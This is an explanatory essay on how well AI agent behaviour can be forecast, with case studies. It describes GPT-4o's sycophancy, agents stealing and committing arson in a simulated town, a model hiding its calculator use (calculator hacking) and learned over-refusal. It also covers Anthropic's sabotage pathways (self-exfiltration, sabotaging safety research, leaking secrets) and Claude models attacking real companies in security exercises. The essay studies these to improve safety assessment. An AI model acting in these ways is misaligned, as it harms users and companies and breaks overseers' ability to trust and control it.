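Investigators had very detailed records but still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They and similar traders never held more than a net 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Eric Hunsader, who runs a market-data company, told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the fund's decision to sell was not the cause, and that a separate sale of contracts had produced more data than computer systems could process.

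In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the market millisecond by millisecond and thought this highly unlikely. They found that orders like Sarao's, placed far from the current price, had little or no effect on later prices. They supported the official explanation, but also found that some trades were reported up to 90 seconds late, and could not tell whether these delays helped cause the crash or resulted from it.

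A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019), suggests that the crash became possible when traders stopped evening out prices between markets. One of the two researchers later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded that "there was no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010).

Experts have studied the records for years and still disagree about the cause, so nobody could have been expected to predict the crash from the fund's order. Aldrich and colleagues write that even if Sarao's trading had been necessary for the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the effect. The general kind of crash was easier to foresee. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 theoretical model in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the traders who normally buy, and prices crash without any bad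 news. Someone who knew that model could have warned that a large, fast sale was dangerous, but couldn't have predicted that Accenture shares would sell for one cent.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

The flash crash spread through traders' responses to one another, but OpenAI caused a problem at scale more directly in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

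OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making the kinds of answers that rate highly more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main rating's influence, which had kept flattery in check.

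Small changes can be dangerous together even if none of them looks dangerous alone. Suppose three changes each weaken a restraint by 20%. Any one of them leaves the restraint at 80% of its original strength, but all three together leave it at 0.8³, or about 51%. If the model starts flattering people when the restraint falls below 60%, testing the changes one at a time won't reveal the problem.

OpenAI had also tested the combined update. The results of its standard tests were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured flattery. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts. It expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

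A user trial was a poor way to detect this problem because people often like flattery. A larger trial would have measured that preference more accurately without showing that it was misleading. Users also gave agreeable answers thumbs-up ratings, and training on those ratings made the model more agreeable, which created a feedback loop.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's built-in instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted quickly, but the update had been available for several days to people who, as the company acknowledged, used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old model couldn't undo any decisions they had made because of the new one.

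OpenAI did not say how many people the update harmed, or publish an experiment that added the changes one at a time. Its explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

### Five towns of ten agents

The letter game allowed only one kind of action. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents more than 120 tools in a simulated town with more than 40 places and live news and weather from New York. The agents had to obtain enough energy to survive. They could talk, trade, steal, burn down buildings, and vote on new laws, although the rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception.

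The researchers ran five versions of the town for 15 days. They kept the rules, roles and starting conditions the same and changed only the models. The crime figures for the first four towns are from Yetman (2026), *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, and the figure for the mixed town is from the study itself.

| Model running the agents | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
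|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 237 |

Agents behaved differently when their neighbours ran on other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. Alternatively, a few early attacks in the all-Grok town may have led to revenge. Under either explanation, testing one Grok agent alone would have been a poor way to predict how they would behave in either town.

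The study also reports that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but three in the mixed one, all by the same agent. Three crimes among more than 8,000 actions are too few to show that the other agents corrupted the Claude agents. Copies of the same model did not always act alike. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, two committed 216 crimes between them and the third committed three. Their different roles may explain some of the difference.

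The agents in the mixed town voted to create a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, passing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter to the newcomer. Like the search for o3's invented mailing list in the AI Village, these preparations began with one false record that several agents treated as true.

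The researchers ran each version of the town several times. The numbers varied between runs, but each model's town developed in broadly the same way every time, and different models' towns had clearly diverged within the first week. This suggests that someone could forecast how such a town will turn out from its first few days, although the researchers did not test any forecasts. The crime figures also depend on the town's design. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that agents could report a crime, but reports had no effect and nobody was punished. The study used only ten agents, so it can't show what would happen with thousands.

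### When totals are easier to predict than their parts

Large numbers often make prediction easier. An insurer can forecast how many houses in a country will burn down next year without knowing which ones, because most fires have separate causes. The number of houses that will flood is much harder to forecast, because one storm can flood thousands.

A formula shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that n agents make errors with variance σ², and that ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors are identical. Then

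variance of the average error = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

Suppose each of 10,000 booking agents typically books ten seats too many or too few. Their average error will typically be 0.1 seats if their errors are uncorrelated, but about 3.2 seats if the correlation is 0.1. Adding more agents would hardly reduce the error in the correlated case, because the second ρ in the formula isn't divided by n.

This explains why the independent music listeners were more predictable as a group than the listeners who saw one another's choices, and why GPT-4o's flattery did not average out across its 500 million users. If people ask 500 million different friends for advice, some friends will be too flattering and others too critical, but a single model that advises everyone can be too flattering to all of them at once.

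Shared behaviour can also help a forecaster who has measured it. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for flattery before the release, it could have predicted the problem for its users in general from a fairly small number of conversations. When copies share a model, the forecaster needs fewer tests to learn about a given habit, but failing to test for an important one has worse consequences.

Reactions can also reduce an effect. If a popular venue raises its prices, agents will look elsewhere, and demand will even out. This makes r negative in the earlier formula. If r is −0.5, the total effect is 1/1.5, or about 0.67 times the original. An error of 0.05 in r would put the total between 0.65 and 0.69, whereas the same error when r was 0.9 gave a range from 7 to 20. Totals are therefore easiest to predict when reactions offset the original change, and hardest when each reaction produces almost one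 more of the same kind.

Strong feedback that always pushes in the same direction can make a group more predictable than its members. A single copy of Llama 3 was about equally likely to start with Q or M, but a population of 24 chose M every time. The music listeners' feedback instead amplified whichever songs happened to do well early, so different songs became hits in different worlds. A forecaster can't tell from one run which kind of feedback a new system has.

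Past stability is also weak evidence of future stability when people or programs can suddenly start acting alike. On an ordinary day, some traders buy while others sell, so even large orders usually have modest effects. On 6 May 2010, many potential buyers withdrew at about the same time, and forecasts based on calmer days failed within minutes.

Even an accurate forecast of the total effect doesn't show who will be affected. Someone might correctly predict that booking agents' tentative enquiries will cause 2% of a city's restaurants to turn away a party on a given Friday. That could help the city decide whether to regulate the agents, but a particular family still wouldn't know whether to book somewhere else.

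## How well an agent's behaviour can be forecast in advance

People can measure how well they forecast an agent's behaviour by writing down a forecast, letting the agent act, and comparing the forecast with what the agent did. In the past two years, researchers have tested forecasts of rare failures, agents' success at programming tasks, and an agent's next action.

### Forecasting where a system will work

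*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes forecasting where a system will work as intended. It illustrates this with six self-driving systems that all average 62.5% performance but do well on different trips. For one system, a simple formula based on how winding the road is predicts performance quite well. For another, the formula uses only the amount of fog. Two more require both measures, and the last two fail so irregularly that there may be no pattern to learn.

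The same average success rate can therefore be much more useful in one agent than in another. Suppose two booking agents each succeed at 62.5% of tasks. One always succeeds for groups of up to 50 people and always fails for larger ones, while the other fails unpredictably for groups of any size. An office manager can safely ask the first agent to book for a party of 40. With the second, the best available forecast for any party is a 62.5% chance of success.

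A company could use such forecasts, which predict only the outcome, to refuse tasks with too high a predicted chance of harm.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in one run out of a million. If its developers test it 10,000 times, they have about a 1% chance of seeing a deletion (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). If customers then run the agent ten million times, it will delete files about ten times. The developers could therefore test carefully, find nothing, and release an agent that is almost certain to do serious damage.

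If an agent completes 10,000 runs without a deletion, its developers can be 95% confident only that the true deletion rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, ten million runs would include about 3,000 deletions.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more runs than finding one. To estimate the rate to within about 10%, developers need to see roughly 100 failures, which would take 100 million runs of this agent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how a small test can show that a model and a version with extra security training both fail rarely, but not whether the training made failures rarer.

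Rare failures matter because people use AI systems so often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people had agents running continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

### Extrapolating from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn about rare failures from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model may answer two requests safely, although one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of requests:

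1. Collect a sample of, say, 1,000 requests of the kind the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate p for each request. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, p can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. If the behaviour can take many forms, generate many answers to each request and count how many show it.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
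4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the fraction of requests that score at least as high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and in one of them log S falls roughly in a straight line.

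For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is a quarter less. A straight line means that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.25 for the riskiest request in 10,000, 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000 and 1.27 for the riskiest in a million. So if the riskiest request in a test of 1,000 produced the behaviour once in 1,000 answers, the forecast for the riskiest in a million would be about once in 18.

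Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error overall was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these large misses involved tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

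Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a large set would show the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single request is very risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The part of the study closest to agents concerned actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of built-in instructions for a model and measured how likely each set made it to choose the bad option in multiple-choice questions. In the cases that matter most, where the small test had found no probability above 50%, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour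 in a more open-ended situation.

The method predicts how often an agent will take a certain kind of step, and it works only for kinds that someone has already thought to define. For example, it could estimate how often a booking agent will lie to a venue, but not when the agent will lie or what will happen as a result.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested requests and that the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be riskiest. They checked the method on real user messages marked as toxic, forecasting the risk that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages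 was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

According to one paper, no forecaster can predict a model's behaviour on rare requests if its behaviour on common ones reveals little about it. The paper instead describes training the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. In a simple simulated world with rare traps, it reduced the error 14-fold, but ordinary training to do the task better helped about as much. The training can presumably work only if its examples include the rare kinds of request, so developers still need to find some of them.

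Another approach is to alter the model so that it fails often, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model fails in 5% of runs, and each of those failing runs is 10,000 times as likely as it would be with the original model. The original's failure rate is then 0.05/10,000, or five in a million, which researchers can estimate from a few hundred runs instead of millions. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Schwarzer and Niekum use a version of this method. They explain that its main weakness is that the estimate becomes very unstable if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. They add that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous.

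### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can also forecast a new model's behaviour by giving it situations that an older model has already handled. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept the start of each conversation, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After release, they counted the same behaviours in real use.

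When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the new method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use messages that caused trouble in the past and cover only some of the 20 behaviours. On the behaviours they cover, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as replaying conversations, because many of the rates hardly changed. But the replayed conversations gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

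The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the test software and the software used in the real product. Without those differences, their largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

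Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. A third model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. With basic simulation, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original files, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

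Like the extrapolation method, replaying conversations predicts how often each kind of step will occur. Its advantage is that people or AI systems can read the new replies and notice behaviour that nobody had defined. Williams and colleagues report that their review would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But a failure that happens once in ten million conversations still has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

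### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A user could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using three models and 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of each model did the task, and other copies estimated its chance of success. Some estimated this beforehand, from the task and the existing code. Others reviewed the finished work but couldn't run tests on it. A third group reviewed the finished work with instructions to look for bugs.

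The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate in ordinary review | Estimate before the task | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
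| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident. Before the task, Gemini's estimates of the chance of success averaged 99%. Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct, because anyone who knows that the agent succeeds 22% of the time can lower its estimates to match. Predicting which tasks the agent will succeed at is much harder, and none of the estimates predicted this well.

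Estimates made before the task began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than ordinary reviews made afterwards, although the reviewers had more information. One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The model that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, citing the difficulty of finding the exact name of an internal setting. The model that saw the finished code estimated 82%, citing logic that looked sound, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking work distracts a reviewer from how hard the task was.

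This advantage may be due to chance, because with only 100 tasks the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap (0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it). The full paper says only that earlier estimates "tend" to do better, but the conference abstract by Kaddour and colleagues omits this qualification.

Estimates made during the task were not much help either. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. A manager who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

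### Predicting the next action

Engineers have a commercial reason to predict an agent's exact next action. Agents spend much of their time waiting for websites and databases to respond. If a faster model correctly predicts the agent's next request, the software can send it early and have the response ready. A prediction usually saves time only if it matches the agent's request exactly, so research on this technique provides an unusually strict test of how well an agent's actions can be forecast.

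*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an agent's next action could be guessed in chess, customer service and web research. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models predict complete tool calls, including details such as the search terms, in web research and customer service. Both papers' figures are for predictions one step ahead.

| Study | Action to predict | Guesses allowed | Correct |
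|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Chess move | 3 | 54.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Customer-service request | Varied | 22–38% |
| Ye and colleagues | Wikipedia search | 3 | Up to 46% |
| Ji and colleagues | Tool call by Qwen3-4B, before training | 1 | 29.1% |
| Ji and colleagues | The same, after training | 1 | 61.2% |

In the chess test, GPT-5 predicted the moves of another copy of GPT-5 that had more time to think. In the customer-service test, the predictor first had to guess what the customer would say, which partly explains the low score.

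Ji and colleagues found that an agent's best predictor was the agent itself. On customer-service tasks, before any training, Qwen3-4B correctly predicted 37% of its own next calls, while smaller models from the same family predicted 25% and 17% of them. Qwen3-4B had to name the call immediately when predicting, but it reasoned before acting. That reasoning often changed its choice, so forecasts that skipped it were less accurate. This is what one would expect if there is often no quicker way to find out what an agent will do than to run its full computation.

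Training on the agent's own past runs doubled its prediction accuracy without making it worse at its tasks. However, Qwen3-4B is a small model, and these results may not hold for the much larger ones that companies use for difficult work. An accuracy of 61% for one step is also far too low to predict a whole route reliably, because the chance of getting ten independent predictions right in a row would be less than 1%.

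The kind of action an agent will take is easier to predict than the action's details. *SPORK* (2026) scored the two separately and found that, on five sets of tasks, a model could predict which tool it would use next when it had barely started reasoning.

### Looking several steps ahead

Few studies report how often a prediction is right two, five or ten steps ahead. Several instead measure whether looking further ahead helps an agent do its task.

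*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) taught a model to draw the predicted result of each planned move, then plan the next move from that picture. The researchers varied how many moves the model made before it saw the real situation again. The tasks were a game like Pac-Man, a maze, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and pushing a T-shaped block into position.

| Moves between real observations | Pac-Man | Maze | Sokoban | Pushing a block |
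|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 62% | 47% | 42% |
| 3 | 38% | 59% | 53% | 24% |
| 5 | 37% | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 21% | 15% | 9% |
| No further observations | 6% | 3% | 19% | 3% |

These are success rates, not forecast accuracies, and the researchers print only selected examples of the predicted pictures. In another test, they replaced the model's pictures with correct ones, and its success at five moves rose from 37% to 81% in Pac-Man but only from 40% to 43% in Sokoban. Wrong predictions therefore caused most of the failures in Pac-Man, where ghosts also move, but few in Sokoban, where nothing moves unless the player pushes it.

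Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, trained a model to forecast its own future actions in order to make it a better agent. Forecasting two steps beyond the current one raised its success rate at simulated science experiments from 64.5% to 72.5%. Forecasting four steps beyond it helped slightly less. They explain that a distant action depends on what the agent will see in the meantime, which the forecast can't include. Their results measure the agent's success, so they don't show how often the forecasts were right.

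How far ahead it is best to forecast may depend more on the task's structure than on a fixed number of steps. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave an agent forecasts of what would follow from its planned action, covering either the next observation, the route to the next milestone, or the whole remaining route. For a booking agent, a milestone might be getting a shortlist of available rooms. In simulated science experiments, the agent succeeded 54.6% of the time without a forecast, 58.5% with the next-observation forecast, 66.7% with the milestone forecast, and 65.6% with the whole-route forecast. On realistic websites, the differences were only a few points, and the whole-route forecast made the agent slightly worse.

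Long forecasts are even harder when other people are involved. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports on language models that simulated games of Diplomacy, in which several players move at the same time. When the model wasn't told what the other players would do, plans looked more successful in its simulation than they were in the real game. An office manager who asked a model to simulate a booking could get a similarly optimistic answer, because the simulated venues might be more cooperative than real ones.

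### Warning of errors before the agent acts

An agent may not need a forecast of its whole route if a system can warn it about its next mistake. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, built a network of actions and results from past runs. Before an agent acts, their system compares the planned action with this network and classifies it, for example as a repeat of an earlier action or as an action whose conditions are not yet met.

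The system chose the right category for 62% to 93% of actions, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. On the travel-planning tasks where it scored 93%, a much simpler method based on word counts did slightly better, so the categories there may have been easy to guess. The warnings helped the agents pass about 15% more of their tasks on average.

Wang and colleagues also found that warnings were the most useful part of a forecast. Of the forecasts that made an agent change its planned action, 77% predicted a failure, compared with 29% of those it ignored. They then trained a system to warn the agent only when it predicted a problem, which raised the agent's success at the science experiments to 78.9%.

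These systems predict familiar types of mistake, but not what the agent will do instead. They also make older forecasts less accurate, because an agent takes a different route once it has been warned.

### How well people forecast

Studies of people forecasting AI systems are less common, and most test something simpler than the route an agent takes to a goal. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as flattery. Their predictions were better than chance for every trait the researchers could analyse, but they generally expected more of the desirable traits and less flattery than the chatbot showed. An office manager who writes instructions for an agent might similarly overestimate how well it will follow their spirit.

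*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used a task closer to forecasting a route. Participants watched three complete examples of a character moving around a simple grid, then watched the start of a new example and predicted the character's next five steps. Other people or short scripts controlled the characters. Researchers could use the same task with language-model agents and compare predictions from people who know only the goal with predictions from people who have also seen earlier runs. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions took a similar test, but they had to find the best moves rather than predict a particular player's.

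### When future use differs from the tests

All these methods work only if future use resembles the tests. A small difference can ruin a forecast. Suppose an agent deletes files once in a million runs on every kind of task its developers tested. After release, 1% of its runs are on a new kind of task, on which it deletes files once in 100 runs. The overall rate is then about one in 10,000, or 100 times the forecast. The forecast would be wrong even if the developers had measured the original rate perfectly.

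Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and warn that attackers may change their requests when they learn how a model responds. Ordinary use changes too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the product may explain some of this. They suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations. But those conversations can't show how a model will behave with tools that nobody has used yet, and a more capable model may attract tasks that people never gave to the old one.

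The examples used for training can also be unrepresentative. Yu and colleagues trained their model to forecast only the actions in successful runs. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, many of the easiest successes came from correctly refusing the customer's request. The model learned to refuse too often, and its success rate fell from 26% to 16%.

Developers can reduce these risks by continuing to forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest requests as they arrive and updating the forecast, which would show whether a model was getting closer to a failure before it happened. This works for failures that gradually become more likely. It would not have helped the testers whose agents reached the real internet, because they were watching for what the agents would do in a simulation.

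## Risk assessments that list the possible routes to harm

Before releasing a model, developers also have to judge whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. They have few, if any, past cases to extrapolate from, so they list the routes by which the model might contribute to one, which they call pathways, and explain why each is unlikely.

An office manager could assess a booking agent in the same way. The list might include overspending, booking the wrong date and sending the guest list to a stranger. For each item, the manager would give a reason not to worry, such as the company card's limit in the case of overspending. The manager can conclude that the agent is safe only if nothing important is missing from the list, or if the reasons also apply to whatever is missing.

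### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) made this kind of argument about Claude Opus 4 in the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report assesses the risk that Opus 4 might, without anyone intending it, take harmful actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave no number because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the exercise as practice for assessing later models.

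The argument starts with three general claims about the model:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- It can't reliably carry out a complex plan without leaving clear signs of what it is doing.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, although it may still act badly in rare, isolated situations.

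Anthropic then applied these claims to nine pathways. For each pathway, the table shows how many harmful actions Anthropic thought it would require, how difficult Anthropic thought the hardest action would be, and how much the model's apparent lack of a motive reassured the company.

| Pathway | Actions needed | Difficulty | Reassurance from lack of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly across many tasks | Many | Low | Strong |
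| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Few | High | Moderate |
| Leaving security weaknesses for later models to use | Few | High | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate number | Moderate | Strong |
| Leaking the developer's secrets | Few | Low | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Few | High | Moderate |
| Running without permission on the developer's computers | Moderate number | High | Moderate |
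| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Distorting the decisions of a major government | Many | Moderate | Strong |

Anthropic chose these routes because it expected nearly all the risk it was assessing to involve one of them or something similar, although none is a catastrophe in itself.

### Why single actions are harder to rule out

A model that undermines research by doing hundreds of tasks badly has to pursue the same aim on hundreds of separate occasions. Anthropic looked for a persistent aim of this kind and found none, so its strongest reassurance about motive is for pathways that need repeated actions. A single harmful action doesn't require a persistent aim, because an unusual set of instructions might provoke it, and testers may never try those instructions.

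A long plan also gives the model more chances to make a mistake that people notice. Suppose each harmful action has a 2% chance of being noticed. A single action then has a 98% chance of going unnoticed, but a plan with 200 such actions has less than a 2% chance. Anthropic expected to withdraw the model or restrict it heavily after a handful of clear attempts at harm.

Some routes to harm take only a few actions but are difficult. To lead researchers far astray by sabotaging a few experiments, Opus 4 would have to work out which experiments mattered most and mislead people who use several methods to check important results. It still made occasional errors in two- and three-digit arithmetic and tried to use programming functions that did not exist.

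Anthropic was least able to rule out leaking secrets, which requires neither persistence nor skill, though it also considered this route to harm the furthest from catastrophe. In a small test, Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run ten times. With only 110 runs, the true leak rate in such situations could still be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level, and a handful of leaks could do serious damage.

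A risk assessment can judge whole groups of routes unlikely from the number and difficulty of their steps, without forecasting the model's exact steps. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a long route is hard to forecast and also hard for an unreliable agent to complete, at least when it can't recover from its mistakes.

### Pathways that nobody listed

A list of pathways can contain only those that someone has thought of. Suppose a developer shows that each of nine pathways has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, so together they add less than 0.1%. Nobody knows how to measure the chance of catastrophe through pathways missing from the list, but if it is 1%, the total is about 1.1%, and further work on the nine will hardly reduce it.

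Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that many pathways exist beyond those on its list and that people don't understand them deeply. It claimed that the same evidence would largely address any other severe pathway involving sabotage. This reasoning works well for missing pathways that need a long or difficult effort, because an unreliable model would probably fail at those too, but it works poorly for a pathway that needs only one simple action.

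Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the risk from eight listed pathways separately from the risk from any others, and argues that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Threat modelling means thinking up ways that harm could happen. A developer can support this claim by showing that many careful people searched and found nothing else, but they could still have missed something.

### What Anthropic's tests missed

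The incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies during security exercises show that such gaps can matter. Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no indication that these incidents would happen or that the models could behave so badly. It had never tried a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one to its tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

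The incidents were not catastrophes, so they don't refute the claim that a catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour, such as reckless attempts to finish a task, but did not foresee how severe it could become or which circumstances would trigger it.

Testers can't try every combination of circumstances. If exercises differ in 20 yes-or-no features, more than a million combinations are possible. But eight well-chosen exercises are enough to include every combination of any two features. One of the eight would have combined mixed signals with an impossible task, although testers would have had to run it many times because agents can act differently each time. Testers would also have had to think of both features beforehand, which is harder.

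The incidents also show that a model's lack of a hidden goal is limited reassurance, because the models did harm while pursuing the task that testers had given them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". The incidents are new evidence of how much the assessors had overlooked, which is a good reason to raise the rating even if each argument still seems sound. The article, however, attributes the increase to uncertainty, not new evidence.

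### METR's review

In October, METR published an outside review of the August assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. But they called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

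The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' agreement is useful as a second judgement of the argument, but their review was not an independent search for pathways to harm that the assessment may have missed.

Limited ability lowers the risk from unlisted pathways as well as listed ones, but developers keep making models more able. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took longer than tens of minutes, whereas the newer models in the 2026 incidents worked for many hours in each run. If a low rating depends mainly on limited ability, the risk will rise as ability does unless other protections improve. If assessment methods can't detect that rise, a later assessment could repeat the low rating when it is no longer accurate.

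METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support another of its claims, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research.

### Limiting what an agent can do

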